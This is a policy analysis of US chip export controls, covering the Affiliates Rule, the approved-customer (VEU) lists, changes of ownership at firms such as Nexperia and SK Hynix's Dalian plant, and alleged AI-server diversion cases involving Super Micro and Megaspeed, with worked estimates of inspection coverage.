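The Entity List doesn't include US persons, and BIS applied the Affiliates Rule's 50 percent test only to foreign companies, so neither covers a company like Aivres. An ordinary sale from one American company to another also isn't an export, so the ultimate-parent test doesn't apply until the goods leave the country. If an approved-customer list had covered domestic sales, Aivres would have had to apply by name and disclose who owned it. An official would then have needed only to recognise the parent, which had been on a public list since 2023.

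### How many companies

Estimates of how many companies the Affiliates Rule would restrict range from thousands to tens of thousands. The most explicit comes from WireScreen (2025), a firm that maps Chinese corporate ownership. It started with roughly 1,300 China-related parties on the Entity List, used its database to find every company in which listed parties held 50 percent or more, and counted more than 20,000.

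That total includes companies that have closed or lost their registration and so can't buy anything. WireScreen did not publish a figure for active companies alone, but it said that only about a third of the listed companies had an active majority-owned subsidiary. The rule would have made no immediate difference to the other two thirds, though it would have discouraged them from setting up such a subsidiary.

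Before BIS published the rule, Kharon (2025) counted thousands of subsidiaries in nearly 100 jurisdictions, compared with 3,396 parties then on the list. Some of those subsidiaries were in the United States, and the final rule excluded them. Sayari's *BIS50* (2025) puts the number in the tens of thousands but doesn't explain how it was calculated. All three firms sell tools or research for checking ownership, so they have an interest in reporting large numbers.

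Even counts of a single company's subsidiaries are uncertain. The Wire China, a news outlet with the same owner as WireScreen, used WireScreen's data to report that Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC together had more than 130 majority-owned subsidiaries. A later article in the same outlet, also using WireScreen's data, gave 131 unrestricted subsidiaries for Huawei alone. The two figures may cover different things, and the difference would matter to an exporter deciding whether to ship.

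BIS expected the rule to produce about 245 extra licence applications a year, roughly one for every 80 companies by WireScreen's count. Both figures could be right, because many subsidiaries never buy American goods and exporters may not bother to apply when they expect a refusal. But if 245 is about right, the rule would have worked mainly by making exporters give up sales, and the number of applications would be a poor measure of its cost.

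### Cost and missing data

Before the Affiliates Rule, a small exporter could check a customer's name against the government's free screening list and be reasonably confident in the result. Under the rule, the list would no longer be complete, and exporters would have to work out ownership for themselves. JD Supra's *Understanding BIS’s Affiliates Rule and Compliance Implications* (2025) argues that they can't comply without information on every foreign customer's owners, up to the ultimate beneficial owner. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Issues “Affiliates Rule” to Dramatically Expand Applicability* adds that this information is hard to get or doesn't exist in many places where these subsidiaries operate.

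BIS replied to most of this in advance. It said in the Federal Register that exporters should already be checking for 50 percent owners because of the Treasury's sanctions, and that private firms sell the necessary data. An exporter who knows that a listed company owns part of a customer, but can't find out how much, can apply for a licence. BIS also said it might publish guidance on particular companies.

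The comparison with the Treasury is fair for a bank that screens every client, but it is less helpful to a maker of laboratory pumps that has never dealt with anyone close to a sanctioned party and now has to trace the shareholders of a distributor in Suzhou. Applying for a licence also leaves questions open. ArentFox Schiff's lawyers asked how BIS would decide an application if it, like the exporter, couldn't determine the ownership, and how much checking it expects when there are no warning signs. They hoped a public internet search would be enough for a small company.

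Exporters also have an incentive not to investigate a customer's ownership. They are liable for a forbidden sale even if they didn't know about the listed owner, but BIS takes knowledge into account when it sets the penalty. A company that finds a listed shareholder but not the size of its stake must halt the sale until it learns the size or gets a licence. A competitor that never looked can ship and risk a penalty, which may be smaller because it didn't know. BIS tells exporters to run compliance programmes suited to their risks, but a careless company may not do so.

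Public records sometimes reveal a subsidiary's ownership. Sayari gives the example of Latamfiberhome, a cable company in Ecuador whose English website doesn't indicate any foreign ownership. Ecuadorian corporate records show that Fiberhome, a Chinese company that BIS listed in 2020, owns 51 percent. Searching the Entity List for Latamfiberhome's name would not reveal this. If Fiberhome sold 2 percent of the company to its Ecuadorian partner, the rule would no longer apply, even if the two companies kept working together as before.

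Much of this burden exists because a denial list leaves the seller to prove a connection that the customer already knows about. Officials who run an approved-customer list can ask the customer for a complete chart of its owners and withhold approval until they get one. They have perhaps a hundred charts to check, whereas exporters under the Affiliates Rule would have had to look for 20,000 companies among buyers worldwide. They can also set an ownership threshold well below 50 percent, and ask who appoints the board and who has lent the company money, because an unclear answer would exclude only one customer. As with front companies, they still need to check the chart against a source other than the applicant.

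## Changes of control after approval

When officials vet a company, they learn who is in charge of it at the time. A change of control is any later event that puts someone else in charge. The company's name, address and staff may stay the same, so a seller who checks the list will still find the company and ship the goods.

The simplest change of control is a sale of shares. If a buyer takes over the whole company, officials can usually learn about it from a register or a newspaper. They are less likely to notice an investor who buys 15 percent, appoints two directors and gets a veto over the budget, because the stake is too small for most ownership tests. Insolvency can shift control without anyone buying shares. A court or a lender may appoint an administrator, who works for the creditors and may sell the business to the highest bidder. A company can also move its headquarters and come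 under a government with different powers over it, or a government may put the existing owner on a denial list.

Approvals can go wrong without a change of control. A company with the same owners may start taking military orders. Officials would have to find this out by checking what it does with the goods, because its share register would not show the change. A government may also decide to stop supplying a customer that has done nothing new.

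### Matrix Churchill

Matrix Churchill was a long-established machine tool maker in the English Midlands. In 1987 it was bought by TMG Engineering, an Iraqi-controlled company whose parent was also Iraqi-controlled, according to the GlobalSecurity.org page *Weapons of Mass Destruction (WMD)*. Two orders for machine tools later led to a prosecution. One came from a Chilean firm, Industrias Cardoen, which wanted the tools for Iraq to make shell fuses. The other came from an Iraqi establishment that wanted to make rocket launcher parts.

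Matrix Churchill was a supplier that applied for export licences, not a customer on an approved list. But Iraq's purchase of the company shows why someone might want to buy a business that already has a good reputation with officials. Iraq no longer had to persuade a British toolmaker to sell to it, because it controlled one with its own engineers and export business.

In 1991, prosecutors took the view that the new owners had fooled the British government, and they charged three senior executives with deceiving it about what the tools were for. The executives replied that the government knew. The company's managing director, Paul Henderson, had been passing information about Iraq to British intelligence, according to a BBC summary reproduced in SourceWatch's *Scott Report*.

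The trial collapsed in 1992. The judge had rejected ministers' attempt to keep most of the relevant documents secret, and Alan Clark, one of the ministers involved, then admitted that he had been "economical with the actualité" in earlier evidence. *The Scott Report*, published by Oxford University Press, recounts that he had known the company was exporting tools that could make shells. The government set up an inquiry under Lord Justice Scott, who published five volumes in 1996.

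exportcontrols.info's *Case Studies of Illicit Procurement Networks*, which draws on Scott's findings, concludes that the government failed to stop illegal exports although it knew companies were lying about the end use. The people who did not know were elsewhere in the state. From August 1988, junior ministers agreed to read the guidelines on exports to Iraq more liberally, which let through machine tools that Britain had previously refused to export. They told neither Parliament nor Customs and Excise, according to MEED's *How the UK backed Saddam*, and Customs then took the company to court.

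A duty to report the new owner would therefore probably not have stopped the exports. The ministers who could have refused the licences had relaxed the policy, and at least one of them knew what the tools could make. Customs might have been better able to act, or to drop the case early, if ministers had been required to record that they had relaxed the policy where customs officers could see it.

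### A factory under its former owner's name

The Dalian case is less dramatic, but it involves an actual approved-customer list. Intel's chip factory in Dalian, China, was a Validated End User. SK Hynix, a South Korean memory chip maker, bought the factory from Intel earlier in 2025, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS says VEU program is loophole* (2025). At the end of August, BIS still listed the factory as Intel Semiconductor (Dalian) Ltd.

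A VEU's duty to report material changes would surely cover selling the whole plant. The public record doesn't show whether the factory reported the sale or whether the committee reviewed the new owner, but the rules did not make the approval lapse on the day of the sale. A supplier who looked up the factory that summer would have found an entry with the correct address and equipment but the wrong company.

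This change was probably harmless because the committee already knew the buyer, SK Hynix, which had another factory on the same list. The weakness is that the approval would have stayed in force, at least for a while, even if the committee had not known the buyer.

Old names can stay on a list for a long time. In May 2026, BIS still listed one of Lam Research's approved offices at an address care of Intel Semiconductor (Dalian), although Chen had reported the new name the previous year in *Intel's Dalian plant officially renamed SK Hynix amid US export controls tightening*. BIS had last amended GE India's entry in February 2012. Officials may have reviewed GE India many times since then without needing to change the entry, but the VEU rules set no expiry date that would force a review.

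BIS's rules for approved chip designers deal with a sale more directly. A change of control requires the designer to submit a request, and the committee then applies all the criteria for a new applicant. Correcting a clerical error is routine. A designer that is dissolved must ask BIS to remove it, but there may be nobody left to send the request. The paragraph on these changes sets no deadline for a request and does not suspend the approval while the committee decides.

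### Approved, then no longer wanted

BIS also removed customers whose owners had not changed. After introducing broad controls on chip equipment in October 2022, it gave Samsung and SK Hynix a waiver to keep supplying their factories in China. In 2023 it replaced the waiver with wider VEU approvals, saying it had worked with the South Korean government to avoid disrupting supply chains, but by August 2025 it was calling the VEU programme a loophole.

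BIS's *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2025) removed Samsung's factory, SK Hynix's factory and the Dalian factory from the list effective 31 December, which gave them four months to prepare. In the notice, BIS did not accuse any of them of misconduct or give any other reason for the removals, and the law did not require it to hold a public consultation first.

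BIS expected about 1,000 extra licence applications a year, at 29.7 minutes each, or 495 hours of work. That is little work for three giant factories, but the estimate covers only the time spent on the applications. The larger burden is that BIS can now refuse a licence or take a long time to grant one.

The factories got annual licences with limits on quantity. These licences exclude equipment for upgrading the technology or expanding capacity (Nam, 2026, *SK hynix faces dilemma between Solidigm investment, Chinese plant expansion*). This suggests BIS disliked VEU status because it let a factory keep receiving approved types of equipment without asking each time, even if the result was a bigger plant in China.

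It can be hard to distinguish keeping a factory going from expanding it. SK Hynix wanted to install equipment in an existing empty cleanroom in Dalian. American officials thought this might be an expansion or upgrade, and the approval was still on hold in November 2026. The company had argued that more production in Dalian would help pay for new plants in New York, according to AsiaOne's *SK Hynix's New York chip plans hit snag over US restrictions* (2026).

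A month later, SK Hynix's American subsidiary, Solidigm, gave up its option to lease the New York site, where it had planned a $45 billion complex. *SK Hynix scraps $45 billion New York chip plan* (Ma, 2026), a Global Times article relaying a Reuters report, blames the stalled approval. Global Times is a Chinese state newspaper with an obvious interest in that explanation. Money may also have been short for other reasons, since SK Hynix had suspended a review of listing Solidigm on the stock market, citing market conditions. Still, a spokesperson for New York's governor also blamed the federal government for failing to clear the way.

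Uncertain access may also encourage customers to buy early. In August, *Samsung, SK Hynix step up China NAND upgrades* (Wang, 2026) reported that the two companies were increasing their equipment spending in China through 2027 and upgrading existing lines. If they were partly stocking up in case they lost access, short approvals had brought forward some of the purchases that BIS wanted to limit. These upgrades are difficult to reconcile with licences that exclude upgrade equipment. The companies may have bought some tools elsewhere, or they and BIS may define "upgrade" differently.

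### Nexperia

Nexperia, a Dutch company that makes chips for cars and consumer electronics, was not on an approved-customer list, but its case shows how quickly a company's standing can change when a government turns against its owner. The Chinese company Wingtech bought Nexperia between 2018 and 2020. BIS put Wingtech on the Entity List in December 2024 because of the risk that it would divert technology to Chinese military users, according to Morgan Lewis' *Dutch and German regulators scrutinize Nexperia transactions amid US export pressures* (2025). The listing made Nexperia a suspect customer even though its owner had not changed.

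Wingtech's listing did not at first cover Nexperia, because Nexperia was a legally separate subsidiary. American officials warned the Dutch in June 2025 that this might not last. Zhang Xuezheng controlled Wingtech and was also Nexperia's chief executive. The Americans said it was "almost certain" that he would have to be replaced, according to minutes quoted in Dutch News' *US officials had warned about "problematic" Nexperia in June* (2025). Van Gerven's *Dutch government intervened to safeguard continuity of Nexperia* (2025) describes how Zhang resisted changes that would have let Nexperia qualify as a fully Dutch company. On 29 September the Affiliates Rule extended the restrictions on Wingtech to the companies it owned. Nexperia told customers that it had a 60-day grace period.

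The Dutch economy minister acted the next day under a law from 1952. The order gave the minister power to block or reverse company decisions that might harm Nexperia or Europe's supply of chips, according to the government's *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act* (2025). The government did not give the American rule as its reason. In its later *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025), officials accused the chief executive of improperly transferring assets, money, technology and knowledge to a foreign entity.

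Meanwhile, some of Nexperia's board members had gone to the Amsterdam Court of Appeal. In October the court's Enterprise Chamber, which handles company disputes, suspended Zhang and put all but one of Nexperia's shares under an administrator. The government says it had no part in that decision.

China had already responded by banning Nexperia's Chinese operations from exporting certain products. The Dutch minister suspended the order on 19 November, after talks with Beijing and nine days after BIS suspended the Affiliates Rule. The court's measures stayed in force. In February 2026 the court ordered an investigation. It found that a rift between Nexperia's Chinese divisions and those in Europe and Southeast Asia had severely disrupted production and seriously threatened deliveries to customers, according to the Amsterdam Court of Appeal's *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia*.

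Wingtech sued in China for 8 billion yuan and the return of its control of Nexperia. A Chinese court froze 2.1 billion yuan of assets. In November, the Dutch court ordered Wingtech not to enforce a Chinese freezing order, with penalties of up to €300 million for breaches of this and other restrictions. Yicai Global's *China’s Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* (2026) reports all three events. Officials appointed by the Dutch court are also asking investors whether they would like to buy a majority or minority stake (Evertiq, *Nexperia officials to sound out investors*, 2026), so control may soon change again.

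An ownership test of who controls Nexperia would give the same answer now as in 2024, because the court says the shares still belong to Yuching Holding, through which Wingtech owns the company. But the administrator has nearly all the votes. If the Affiliates Rule returns in January, it would, read literally, still cover Nexperia, even though Wingtech can no longer outvote anybody there. The committee could grant an exemption. An approval in Nexperia's name might also cover both the Chinese and European divisions, which are in dispute with each other.

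### How quickly a list goes out of date

The following example is illustrative, and its rates are assumptions. A government approves 100 organisations and reviews each of them every three years. Each has a 5 percent yearly rate of changes of control, independent of the others. The share that has changed hands at least once after *t* years is

1 − e^(−0.05*t*).

After three years this is 1 − e^(−0.15), or about 0.14. By the time of the review, then, 14 of the 100 organisations have had a change of control since officials last looked. If the reviews are spread evenly over the three years, the average at any moment is

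1 − (1 − e^(−0.15))/0.15 ≈ 0.07,

or about seven organisations. Without any reviews, half the list would have changed hands after 14 years, which is roughly how long GE India's entry has stood unamended.

Suppose a government has approved 100 customers and reviews each one every three years, and about five change control each year. At any time, an average of about seven would be controlled by people officials haven't reviewed. Yearly reviews would reduce that to about two and a half, but officials would have to do 100 reviews a year instead of 33, and about 95 of them would find the same people in charge. That's a lot of work if each review is as thorough as the first, and officials under pressure will be tempted to copy last year's answer.

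A duty to notify looks far more efficient because only about five organisations a year have anything to report, but hostile new owners may not comply. Suppose that one new owner in 50 is hostile, that honest owners always report and that hostile ones never do. The average number of unreported changes on the list falls from seven to about 0.15, so the list looks almost completely up to date. But the chance that a hostile owner takes over at least one approved organisation during the three years is about 26 percent, the same as without the duty.

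The duty to report changes of control is still worth having, because a customer's failure to report one is a reason for suspicion. Officials can compare their list with company registers and news of mergers, ignore the changes that customers reported, and look closely at the rest. This works only for changes that leave a public trace. It would miss a private agreement that lets a lender choose a customer's directors.

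### What each remedy costs

| Remedy | What sets it off | What it can miss | Cost to a customer that depends on access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to notify | A report from the customer | Owners with something to hide | Small, if the rule says clearly what to report |
| Automatic lapse | The change of control | Nothing in law, but somebody must notice | Loss of access on the day of a sale or insolvency |
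| Expiry date | The calendar | Changes between renewals | No certainty beyond the date |
| Fresh review | A report, a tip or a date | Whatever the first vetting missed | A wait, perhaps without access |
| Investment screening | A proposed purchase | An owner who becomes unacceptable later | A delayed or blocked sale |

A rule that requires approved companies to report changes of control needs precise wording. "Material change" clearly covers a takeover, but a company might be honestly unsure whether it covers a new lender or a director who also sits on a foreign board. A list of events that must be reported, with a deadline in days, would remove most of the doubt. It should include board rights, large loans, insolvency proceedings and a move of headquarters, since people could use other routes to avoid a rule that mentions only share sales. A company may want to keep merger talks secret,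 so officials would need to accept confidential notice before a deal closes.

Automatic lapse is stricter because the approval ends even if the new owner says nothing. The owner can no longer claim that the old approval covers it, and a seller who hears about the takeover knows to stop. Applying the rule to every customer immediately is dangerous. A hospital that uses an AI model to find security holes in its network might lose access on the day it enters insolvency, when it can least afford a replacement. Bidders for a company in financial trouble would also offer less if its access ended with the sale. A lapse also would not remove any copy of a model's weights that the customer already held.

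A grace period reduces this harm, and governments have chosen very different lengths. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply with Commerce's letter of June 2026. Nexperia expected 60 days, and the three chip factories in China had four months. According to Morrison Foerster, the November 2026 rule on remote access gives data centres 90 days to get a licence if they already provide significant computing power to companies with Chinese headquarters or parents. A long period protects an honest customer but also gives a hostile owner longer to use what it has bought. For most changes, officials could let existing use continue but bar new sites, users and products until they have reviewed the new owner. They could reserve an immediate cut-off for buyers they have specific reason to fear.

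Expiry dates work even if nobody reports or notices a change of control. They suit a customer with short-term needs, such as a company testing its software for a month, but not a chip factory that plans its equipment years ahead. They also give the government bargaining power over customers who have followed every rule. That may be part of their appeal to officials, but a company that might lose access every year will look for another supplier. Renewing approvals automatically unless officials object would be easier for customers, but an approval might then continue for years without review.

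The other remedies depend on a fresh review, since a notice or an expired approval achieves little if nobody examines the new owner. BIS's rule for chip designers rightly applies all the original criteria in that review. How much the review disrupts the customer depends mostly on whether it keeps access in the meantime. Most businesses could survive a 30-day wait, which is the VEU committee's limit, but repeated questions from officials could make the wait much longer.

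Investment screening is the only remedy in the table that can be used before the new owner takes over. A government examines a proposed purchase and can block it or attach conditions. This protects an approved-customer list only if the officials who screen investments know who is on the list and have power over that kind of purchase. A government can screen purchases of companies on its own territory but has no direct say over the sale of an approved customer abroad.

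Screening also assesses the buyer at the time of the sale. Wingtech completed its purchase of Nexperia about four years before BIS listed it. By 2025 the Dutch government could no longer block the purchase. Baker McKenzie's *Dutch government uses rare emergency powers to intervene in Chinese-owned Nexperia* (2025) describes how it instead issued an order under a law written for national emergencies. The order could last at most a year, according to Loyens & Loeff's *Government intervention*. A condition agreed at the time of the purchase, such as the owner giving up its votes if an allied government listed it, might have been less disruptive. But Wingtech would have had to agree to this in advance, and the Dutch would have been letting US decisions determine who ran a Dutch company.

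## Resale and diversion by approved buyers

An approved buyer can be who it says it is, have the same owners as when it was approved, and still let the technology go to someone else. It can resell the goods after they arrive. The goods can also go somewhere other than the approved address, which is called diversion in transit. Or the buyer can keep the goods on site and use them for an outsider, for instance by running a weapons designer's calculations on its own computers.

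An inspector needs to look for different evidence of each kind of diversion. If thieves redirect a shipment on the way, an honest buyer will complain that it never came. If the buyer resells the goods, they will be missing from the site, and anyone who counts them should notice. If the buyer keeps the goods but uses them for an outsider, the count will be correct, and only records of how they were used could show the problem.

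Resale is often innocent. A company that replaces its servers every four years will want to sell the old ones, and a ban on all resale would make new servers more expensive to own. So governments usually require permission for a resale, and they also need a way to detect sales made without it.

### Bookkeeping for uranium

For nuclear material, inspectors can use bookkeeping to test a country's promise not to pass it on without the supplier's consent. Each plant records what it held at the start of a period, what came in and what went out. These figures show how much it should have at the end:

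expected stock = opening stock + receipts − shipments.

The plant then measures what it really has, and inspectors check both the records and the measurements. Any difference is called material unaccounted for.

Suppose a plant ships 200 drums of uranium to a fuel factory abroad. If the factory reports receiving 180, the two sets of records do not match and somebody has to explain the other 20. If the factory reports nothing, the shipment stays open in the accounts. Sender and receiver report separately, so a thief would have to falsify both sets of records. This check is much weaker if one party controls both sets, or if the receiver does not have to report. A whole cargo could then disappear after a properly approved sale without leaving any discrepancy in the seller's records.

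Measurement error is another limit. A plant that handles 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1 percent could be short 80 kilograms, enough for several bombs, without the accounts showing anything unusual.

Advanced AI chips are hard to track because they pass through many companies, although being countable and having serial numbers should make tracking easier. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee in December 2026 that the company sells chips to computer makers, which build them into servers with other companies' parts and sell the servers to data centres or cloud providers (The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling*, 2026). Each company knows its own customer, so an investigator tracing a chip has to combine records from several companies in different countries, at least one of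 which may be lying.

### The Super Micro case

The most detailed public account of chip diversion comes from a prosecution in New York. In March 2026, prosecutors charged three people linked to the American server maker Super Micro: Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and board member; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker. According to the Justice Department's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, the three arranged for a Southeast Asian company, which the indictment calls Company-1, to order servers that were really for customers in China. Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors say at least $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025.

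No government had approved Company-1 as a customer. Super Micro's compliance staff had to decide whether to sell to it, and they did not simply wave the orders through. As the orders grew, they put shipments on hold and began audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment. The summary describes how the suspects allegedly got past each check:

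| What the check was meant to establish | What the staff or inspectors had to go on | What prosecutors allege |
|---|---|---|
| Company-1 would use the servers itself | Company-1's documents and messages | They were false |
| It had room for them | Leases for data-centre space | Some were false |
| It still had them in August 2025 | An audit by the manufacturer | Non-working replicas stood in for servers already in China |
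| It still had them in December 2025 | A visit by Commerce Department officials | The suspects prepared some of the same replicas |

The staff asked sensible questions but, if the allegations are true, made the mistake of relying on answers from people who had an interest in the sale. A landlord or an electricity company could have given a more independent answer about data-centre space. If a server with eight advanced chips costs between $300,000 and $500,000, $2.5 billion would buy roughly 5,000 to 8,000 servers. At about 10 kilowatts each, even 5,000 would need 50 megawatts. Few buildings have a supply that large, and the electricity company would know which ones do.

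The audits also failed because labels on boxes don't show whether the machines inside are real. Prosecutors say the suspects staged thousands of replicas. A replica can't start up, run a test program or report the identity of its chips, so opening and switching on even a few dozen machines picked by the auditor would probably have exposed the scheme. The Justice Department has not said whether the replicas fooled the Commerce officials.

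Prosecutors also say that two of the suspects worked for the seller, and that they took steps to lift the holds and arranged for a "friendly" auditor. An approved-customer list normally relies on the seller to turn away everyone else, but here a member of the seller's board was allegedly helping to divert the goods. A compliance department will struggle to refuse people who can influence its decisions, so somebody outside sales should have the power to release a blocked shipment.

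Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 (Freifeld, 2026, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*). He admitted four counts, including conspiracies to break export controls, smuggle goods and defraud the United States (AsiaOne, 2026, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*). His plea is strong evidence that there was a scheme, but it does not prove what anyone else did. Liaw denies the charges (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). Chang was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the case. They did not charge Super Micro, which says that the three deceived it. The company's independent directors have opened an investigation that includes its export compliance programme.

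### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, bought Nvidia chips and allegedly passed on more than $7.5 billion worth to Chinese companies through subsidiaries in the region, according to Ang's *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’* (2026). Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. US authorities have opened a criminal investigation, but no charges against Megaspeed or Nvidia had been reported by 11 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026).

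The *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026) gives the official chronology. Commerce noticed suspicious activity and began investigating in 2024. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents and Singaporean police visited the company and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took over.

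At least five months passed between the start of the investigation and Nvidia's decision to stop selling. Investigators may have had a good reason to wait, since a sudden ban could alert suspects that they were being watched. But more chips could be lost with each month of waiting. A government that runs an approved-customer list faces the same choice whenever it suspects a customer. It could limit the losses while it waits by delaying or shrinking shipments for some ordinary-looking reason, though that would be hard on an innocent customer.

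Jensen Huang gave senators a different reason for the ban. He said Megaspeed would not let Nvidia's staff look inside some boxed servers during a site visit. "We got the impression they did not want us to look," he said, according to Mollman (2026), in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*. The two explanations are compatible, because the request for records could have prompted the visit or made its result look worse. If Huang's account is right, the visit was useful even though the staff did not see the servers. Nvidia could treat the refusal as reason enough to stop selling without proving a diversion, and officials running an approved-customer list could do the same.

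Indonesian officials raided the office of a Megaspeed subsidiary as part of an inquiry requested by the FBI and found unused server racks without the chips, according to Ang. This suggests that nobody had installed the chips at that site, but it doesn't show where they went. A company could have moved them to another data centre for legitimate reasons. In November, Malaysia was still checking whether anyone had re-exported chips from the country and, if so, whether that was legal.

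For years Huang was certain that nobody was diverting Nvidia's chips to China, according to CBS News' *Huang's testimony contrasts with past remarks on China and chips* (2026). On 1 December, he conceded in closed testimony to House members that some had ended up there, Gioino (2026) reports in *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*. Two days later he told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it."

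Jensen Huang was more guarded about Megaspeed. In his *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he wrote that he "did not believe Megaspeed was diverting chips to China", and he defended his earlier assurances when Senator Elizabeth Warren suggested he had lied. He also testified that he first learned in 2025 that it might be doing so. He may have known of the suspicion without believing it. A Republican senator has demanded the letters that would show what Commerce told Nvidia, which should be more reliable evidence than anyone's memory.

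His claim that Nvidia never sold restricted chips to a customer it *believed* was diverting them also sets a low bar, because a seller that asks few questions will seldom form that belief. As with the ownership checks that exporters may prefer not to make, a rule based on what sellers believed rewards them for not asking, unless it also specifies what they must find out.

### How much has gone to China

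By mid-November 2026, prosecutors under the Trump administration had charged 17 defendants in six semiconductor smuggling investigations, according to the two departments, which put the alleged total only at "billions of dollars' worth". The Justice Department alleges that one group sought millions of dollars' worth of chips from a Californian hardware company to send to China through Thailand (*Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged*). In August, Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people, including one from Nvidia and two from Super Micro, with illegally exporting servers to mainland China (Associated Press, *Taiwan Charges 9 Over Illegal AI Server Exports to China*, 2026).

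The dollar figures in these cases measure different things:

| Case | Alleged value | What the figure counts | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super Micro servers | $2.5 billion | Everything Company-1 bought in 2024 and 2025 | One guilty plea; one defendant denies the charges |
| The same servers | At least $510 million | Servers sent to China in a few weeks of 2025 | As above |
| Megaspeed | More than $7.5 billion | Chips allegedly passed to Chinese companies | Criminal investigation, no charges reported by 11 November |
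| Thai route | Millions of dollars | Chips the defendants tried to get | Three people charged |

At the server prices assumed above, $510 million would buy 1,000 to 1,700 servers, or about 8,000 to 14,000 chips. The full $2.5 billion would buy 40,000 to 67,000 chips. These ranges reflect only uncertainty about the price. The larger uncertainty is how many of Company-1's purchases went to China.

Adding up the rows would not give a reliable total for smuggling. Some of the allegations may be false or exaggerated, but the rows also leave out schemes that investigators haven't found, and careful smugglers are less likely to be caught. A rise in prosecutions would not prove that smuggling has increased, because investigators may be looking harder.

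Chips can also end up with the wrong company before anyone ships a server. Many chip companies design chips but pay a factory, called a foundry, to make them. A designer might place an order for another company that could not get the chips itself. The foundry would deliver to the right customer at the right address, and the designer would then pass the chips on. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) sets out extra checks for foundries and for the companies that package and test chips, as part of the same effort as the list of approved chip designers. A foundry has an advantage over a server maker because it sees the design before production. If a small company that has never sold a data-centre chip orders a very large and advanced one, the foundry can ask who it is for while it still has the chips.

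### Five countries

BIS justified its November 2026 licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil by calling them countries with "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The cases above help explain the inclusion of the first four, but none involves Brazil. Megaspeed has its head office in Singapore and a subsidiary in Indonesia, Malaysia is looking for re-exported chips, and the Californian chips were allegedly meant to travel through Thailand.

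If Company-1 was in one of the five countries, its orders would now need government approval as well as the manufacturer's. The extra approval would not help much if officials accepted the same leases and end-user statements. But officials can also ask other agencies and the host government about a buyer, and they don't earn anything from the sale.

Smugglers may respond by moving to a sixth country. BIS has made this harder by restoring earlier licence requirements for several other groups of countries, as Morrison Foerster notes, and the commerce secretary can add more. BIS also warned that governments that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or a lower status under US export rules. This pressures governments to police their own companies, as the assurances in nuclear trade are supposed to do, but these governments have made no such promises, and the US would impose the penalties.

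The governments reacted cautiously. Singapore said it did not condone companies using their links with Singapore to get round other countries' laws. Thailand's vice-minister for commerce said that "we don't want to be a hub for transshipment" to China and promised closer scrutiny of data centres. Indonesia asked its industry how the rule might affect investment. A law-abiding data centre operator in Jakarta now has to wait for a licence because of what other companies may have done, while an American-owned operator in the same city may be exempt. This difference is easier to defend if American owners watch their chips more closely, and the charges against a co-founder of an American server maker are a reason to check whether they do.

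### What an end-use check can show

An end-use check is an official visit or inquiry to see whether an item is where it should be and whether the customer is using it as promised. Before approval, officials can inspect the premises. After delivery, they can look for the goods in what BIS calls a post-shipment verification. The December 2025 visit to Company-1 was one of these.

A visit shows only what is at one site on one day. Servers can be moved afterward, and a customer with several sites can show officials one that complies. Officials visiting a site in another country usually need the host government's cooperation, as when Singaporean police accompanied the BIS agents to Megaspeed. Arranging this takes time, and more people learn of the visit. The suspects in the Super Micro case knew about the Commerce visit early enough to prepare for it.

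Boxed servers, which feature in both big cases, are a particular problem because an inspector can't test a machine that isn't plugged in. A warehouse full of them is not suspicious in itself, since companies often buy servers months before their data centre is ready. An approval could require the customer to install the servers within, say, six months or explain the delay, and to let officials open any box they choose. The deadline would annoy customers whose building work was running late, but opening boxes would be little trouble for an honest customer.

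Even a thorough check may come too late to recover the servers. If officials find replicas, the real ones are already somewhere else. Officials can still stop future shipments and try to prosecute, which may deter others. The main charge in the Super Micro case carries up to 20 years in prison.

### Ten visits to a hundred sites

Officials can't visit every site all the time, so they have to choose. Suppose there are 100 approved sites, 10 of which have diverted goods, and officials inspect 10 sites at random. The chance that the first site they pick is honest is 90 in 100. If it is, the chance for the second is 89 in 99, and so on. The chance that all ten visits are to honest sites is

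(90/100) × (89/99) × … × (81/91) ≈ 0.33, or 33 percent.

The officials therefore have a 67 percent chance of visiting at least one guilty site, but on average they will visit only one of the ten, and the other nine will carry on. To reduce the chance of missing all ten to below 5 percent, they would need to visit 25 sites, which would still include only two or three guilty ones on average.

These figures hold only if inspectors always recognise a diversion when they visit the site. If well-made replicas fool them half the time, the chance of finding nothing in ten visits rises from 33 to about 59 percent. Officials would then have to visit about twice as many sites to find the same number of diversions, or bring someone who can test the machines, which is probably cheaper.

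Better information about where to look helps more than either. Suppose inspectors use warning signs, such as unexplained growth in orders or a data centre with too little power, to narrow the 100 sites to 20, and that 8 of the 10 guilty sites are among them. Ten random visits within that group would find four guilty sites on average instead of one, and would almost always find at least one.

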